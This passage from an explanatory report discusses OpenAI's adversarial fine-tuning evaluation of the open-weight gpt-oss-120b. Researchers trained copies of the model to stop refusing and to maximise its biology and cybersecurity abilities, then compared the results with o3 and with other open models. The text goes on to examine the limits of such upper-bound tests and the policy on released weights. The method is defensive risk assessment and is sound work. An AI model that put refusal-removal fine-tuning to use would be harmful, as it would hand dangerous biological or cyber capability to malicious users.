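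Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They trained one copy to stop refusing requests, and others to perform as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity, with access to suitable tools. They compared the results with the leading open models of the time and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level.

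In biology, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity, it did worse than o3. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field, even after this training.

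Compared with other open models, the fine-tuned model was generally the strongest in biology, though usually by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues gave the other models no such training, which they note understates what those models could do. They also found that another open model already scored about as well as the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b on most tests. They concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities available to the public without advancing the frontier much, and this helped OpenAI decide to go ahead.

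### How high is the upper bound?

The name promises more than the method can deliver. If evaluators train a model with a budget b, then

best score they achieve ≤ highest score anyone could achieve with b.

Strictly, Wallace and colleagues' result is a lower limit on what the model could do. It is a safe estimate of an attacker's success only if the evaluators have better data, skills and computing resources than the attacker. That was a reasonable assumption for most attackers in 2025, because the evaluators used OpenAI's own training methods and preparing some of their data took more expertise than a novice would have. The assumption becomes weaker as data methods improve and other people learn to use them.

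The study also relied mainly on further reinforcement learning, which can show what better data adds late in training, but not what the same data would have done during pretraining. In the experiments with invented biographies, for example, practice questions helped only if they were in the pretraining data. An upper-bound test of an old model therefore provides little evidence about a new model pretrained on better data, so evaluators have to test the new model separately.

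When OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, it removed some harmful material from the pretraining text and used about half as much of several biology datasets as usual. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained without the same reduction. The two did about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may therefore gain little in the short term by adding biology text to the pretraining. But halving a dataset is a mild change, and a large model can often learn from what remains. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if someone added material that the model had never seen.

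Asking the fine-tuned model the same question repeatedly and taking its most common answer didn't raise its biology scores. This method would miss a correct answer that the model gives only once in a hundred attempts. Wallace and colleagues also left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracked, because they thought the model was far from the High level and further fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

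### Why released weights need this test most

The developer of a closed model controls who can fine-tune it. If a new dataset appears, the developer can test its effect on the model before offering the updated version to customers, and can restrict or withdraw the model if the result is worrying. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the model on the new data, and the developer can't recall the copies. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss therefore says that testing should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious user could modify the model.

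In the EU, someone who adds a small, powerful dataset to an open model stays far below the one-third limit, so the rule for modifications doesn't require them to test the result. The original developer's assessment before release may be the last one anyone is required to do, so it should allow for both present and future improvements in data.

Closed models need some of the same caution because someone could steal their weights. Anthropic's 2025 policy required evaluators to consider the fine-tuning that a realistic attacker could afford, and to allow for improvements in the months after testing. For public weights, the relevant period is much longer because copies can circulate for years.

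Comparing each new open model only with existing ones can also miss a gradual increase in danger. If each release is slightly more capable than the last, every developer could conclude that its own model adds little, yet the total increase after ten releases could be large. Wallace and colleagues also checked their model against a fixed danger level, which prevents this as long as the level doesn't move. Later upper-bound tests of models already released would help too. Released weights can't be recalled, but the tests would show how much new data had raised the abilities already available to the public, and whether the next developer should release its weights.
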